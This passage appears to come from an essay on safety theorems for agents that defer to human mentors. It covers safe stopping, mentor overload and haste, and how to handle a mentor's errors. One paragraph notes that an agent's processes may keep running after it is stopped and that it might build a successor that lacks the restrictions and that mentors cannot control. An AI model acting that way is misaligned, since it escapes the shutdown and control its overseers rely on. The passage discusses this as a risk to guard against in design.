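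Under the theorems, a mentor who takes over has to know only one safe action, while a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise every dangerous proposal, including new and complicated ones. For example, an operator may not know which of ten valves would cause a leak but can still be sure that turning off the pump is safe. When choosing mentors, a developer should therefore test whether they can reliably find a safe action in rare situations, even if it gets little done.

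Stopping is often that action, but only if someone has designed the task to make stopping safe. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, while a car in the fast lane has to reach the hard shoulder first. Kosoy's scheme for limiting questions assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, which Kosoy notes is open to question. Christiano asked whether many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. If a storm causes every delivery drone in a city to request help, and 20 operators have to answer 2,000 requests, each drone needs a way to land without an answer.

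Processes the agent has already started may also continue after it is stopped. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor might be unable to control. Developers have to restrict such actions separately.

#### Time to answer

In all four models, the environment doesn't change while the mentor chooses an action. Real mentors may have only seconds to choose, and haste seems to increase errors much more than high stakes do. A mentor with a 1% chance of a fatal error on each of 20 questions has an 82% chance of getting through all of them without one. If haste multiplied the error rate by 11, the largest factor that the HEART method allows for shortage of time, that chance would fall to about 10%.

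The agent should therefore ask early, while it can still wait safely. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that gives its driver two seconds to respond covers 60 metres before the driver acts. If the car slows down as soon as the road becomes unfamiliar, the driver has more time and will probably respond better. Asking earlier also means asking more often, including about situations the agent could have handled. That may be worthwhile for irreversible decisions, but too many needless requests could make mentors careless.

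#### After a mentor's first serious error

A developer should decide in advance what happens when a mentor causes a serious event, because the theorems differ in what they promise afterwards:

| Result | What it promises once a mentor has caused the event |
|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Nothing more about that event |
| Cohen and colleagues | The same limits, based on how likely the demonstrator is to cause it |
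| Plaut and colleagues | Regret stays low even if the agent repeats the mentor's error in similar situations |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The optimising policy still cannot cause the next occurrence until the count runs out |

If *L* is large enough, the golden-handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor immediately after the event first happens, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor can then shut it down. But that mentor may be the one who just made the mistake, and may not realize it was a mistake. Control should pass to someone else, preferably someone who doesn't rely on the same instruments. That person can keep the agent stopped until the developer finds out whether the error was a slip or a misconception.

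Someone also has to notice the error. A mentor's mistake that lowers the agent's reward gives the agent evidence against repeating it, but if the reward stays high, the agent learns to treat a new and possibly profitable action as safe. The most damaging mistakes for these agents are therefore those that look like successes, such as a grip that weakens the part but still gets it into the slot. Before a mentor's new action becomes a precedent, the developer should check its results with a measurement that doesn't depend on the mentor's judgment.
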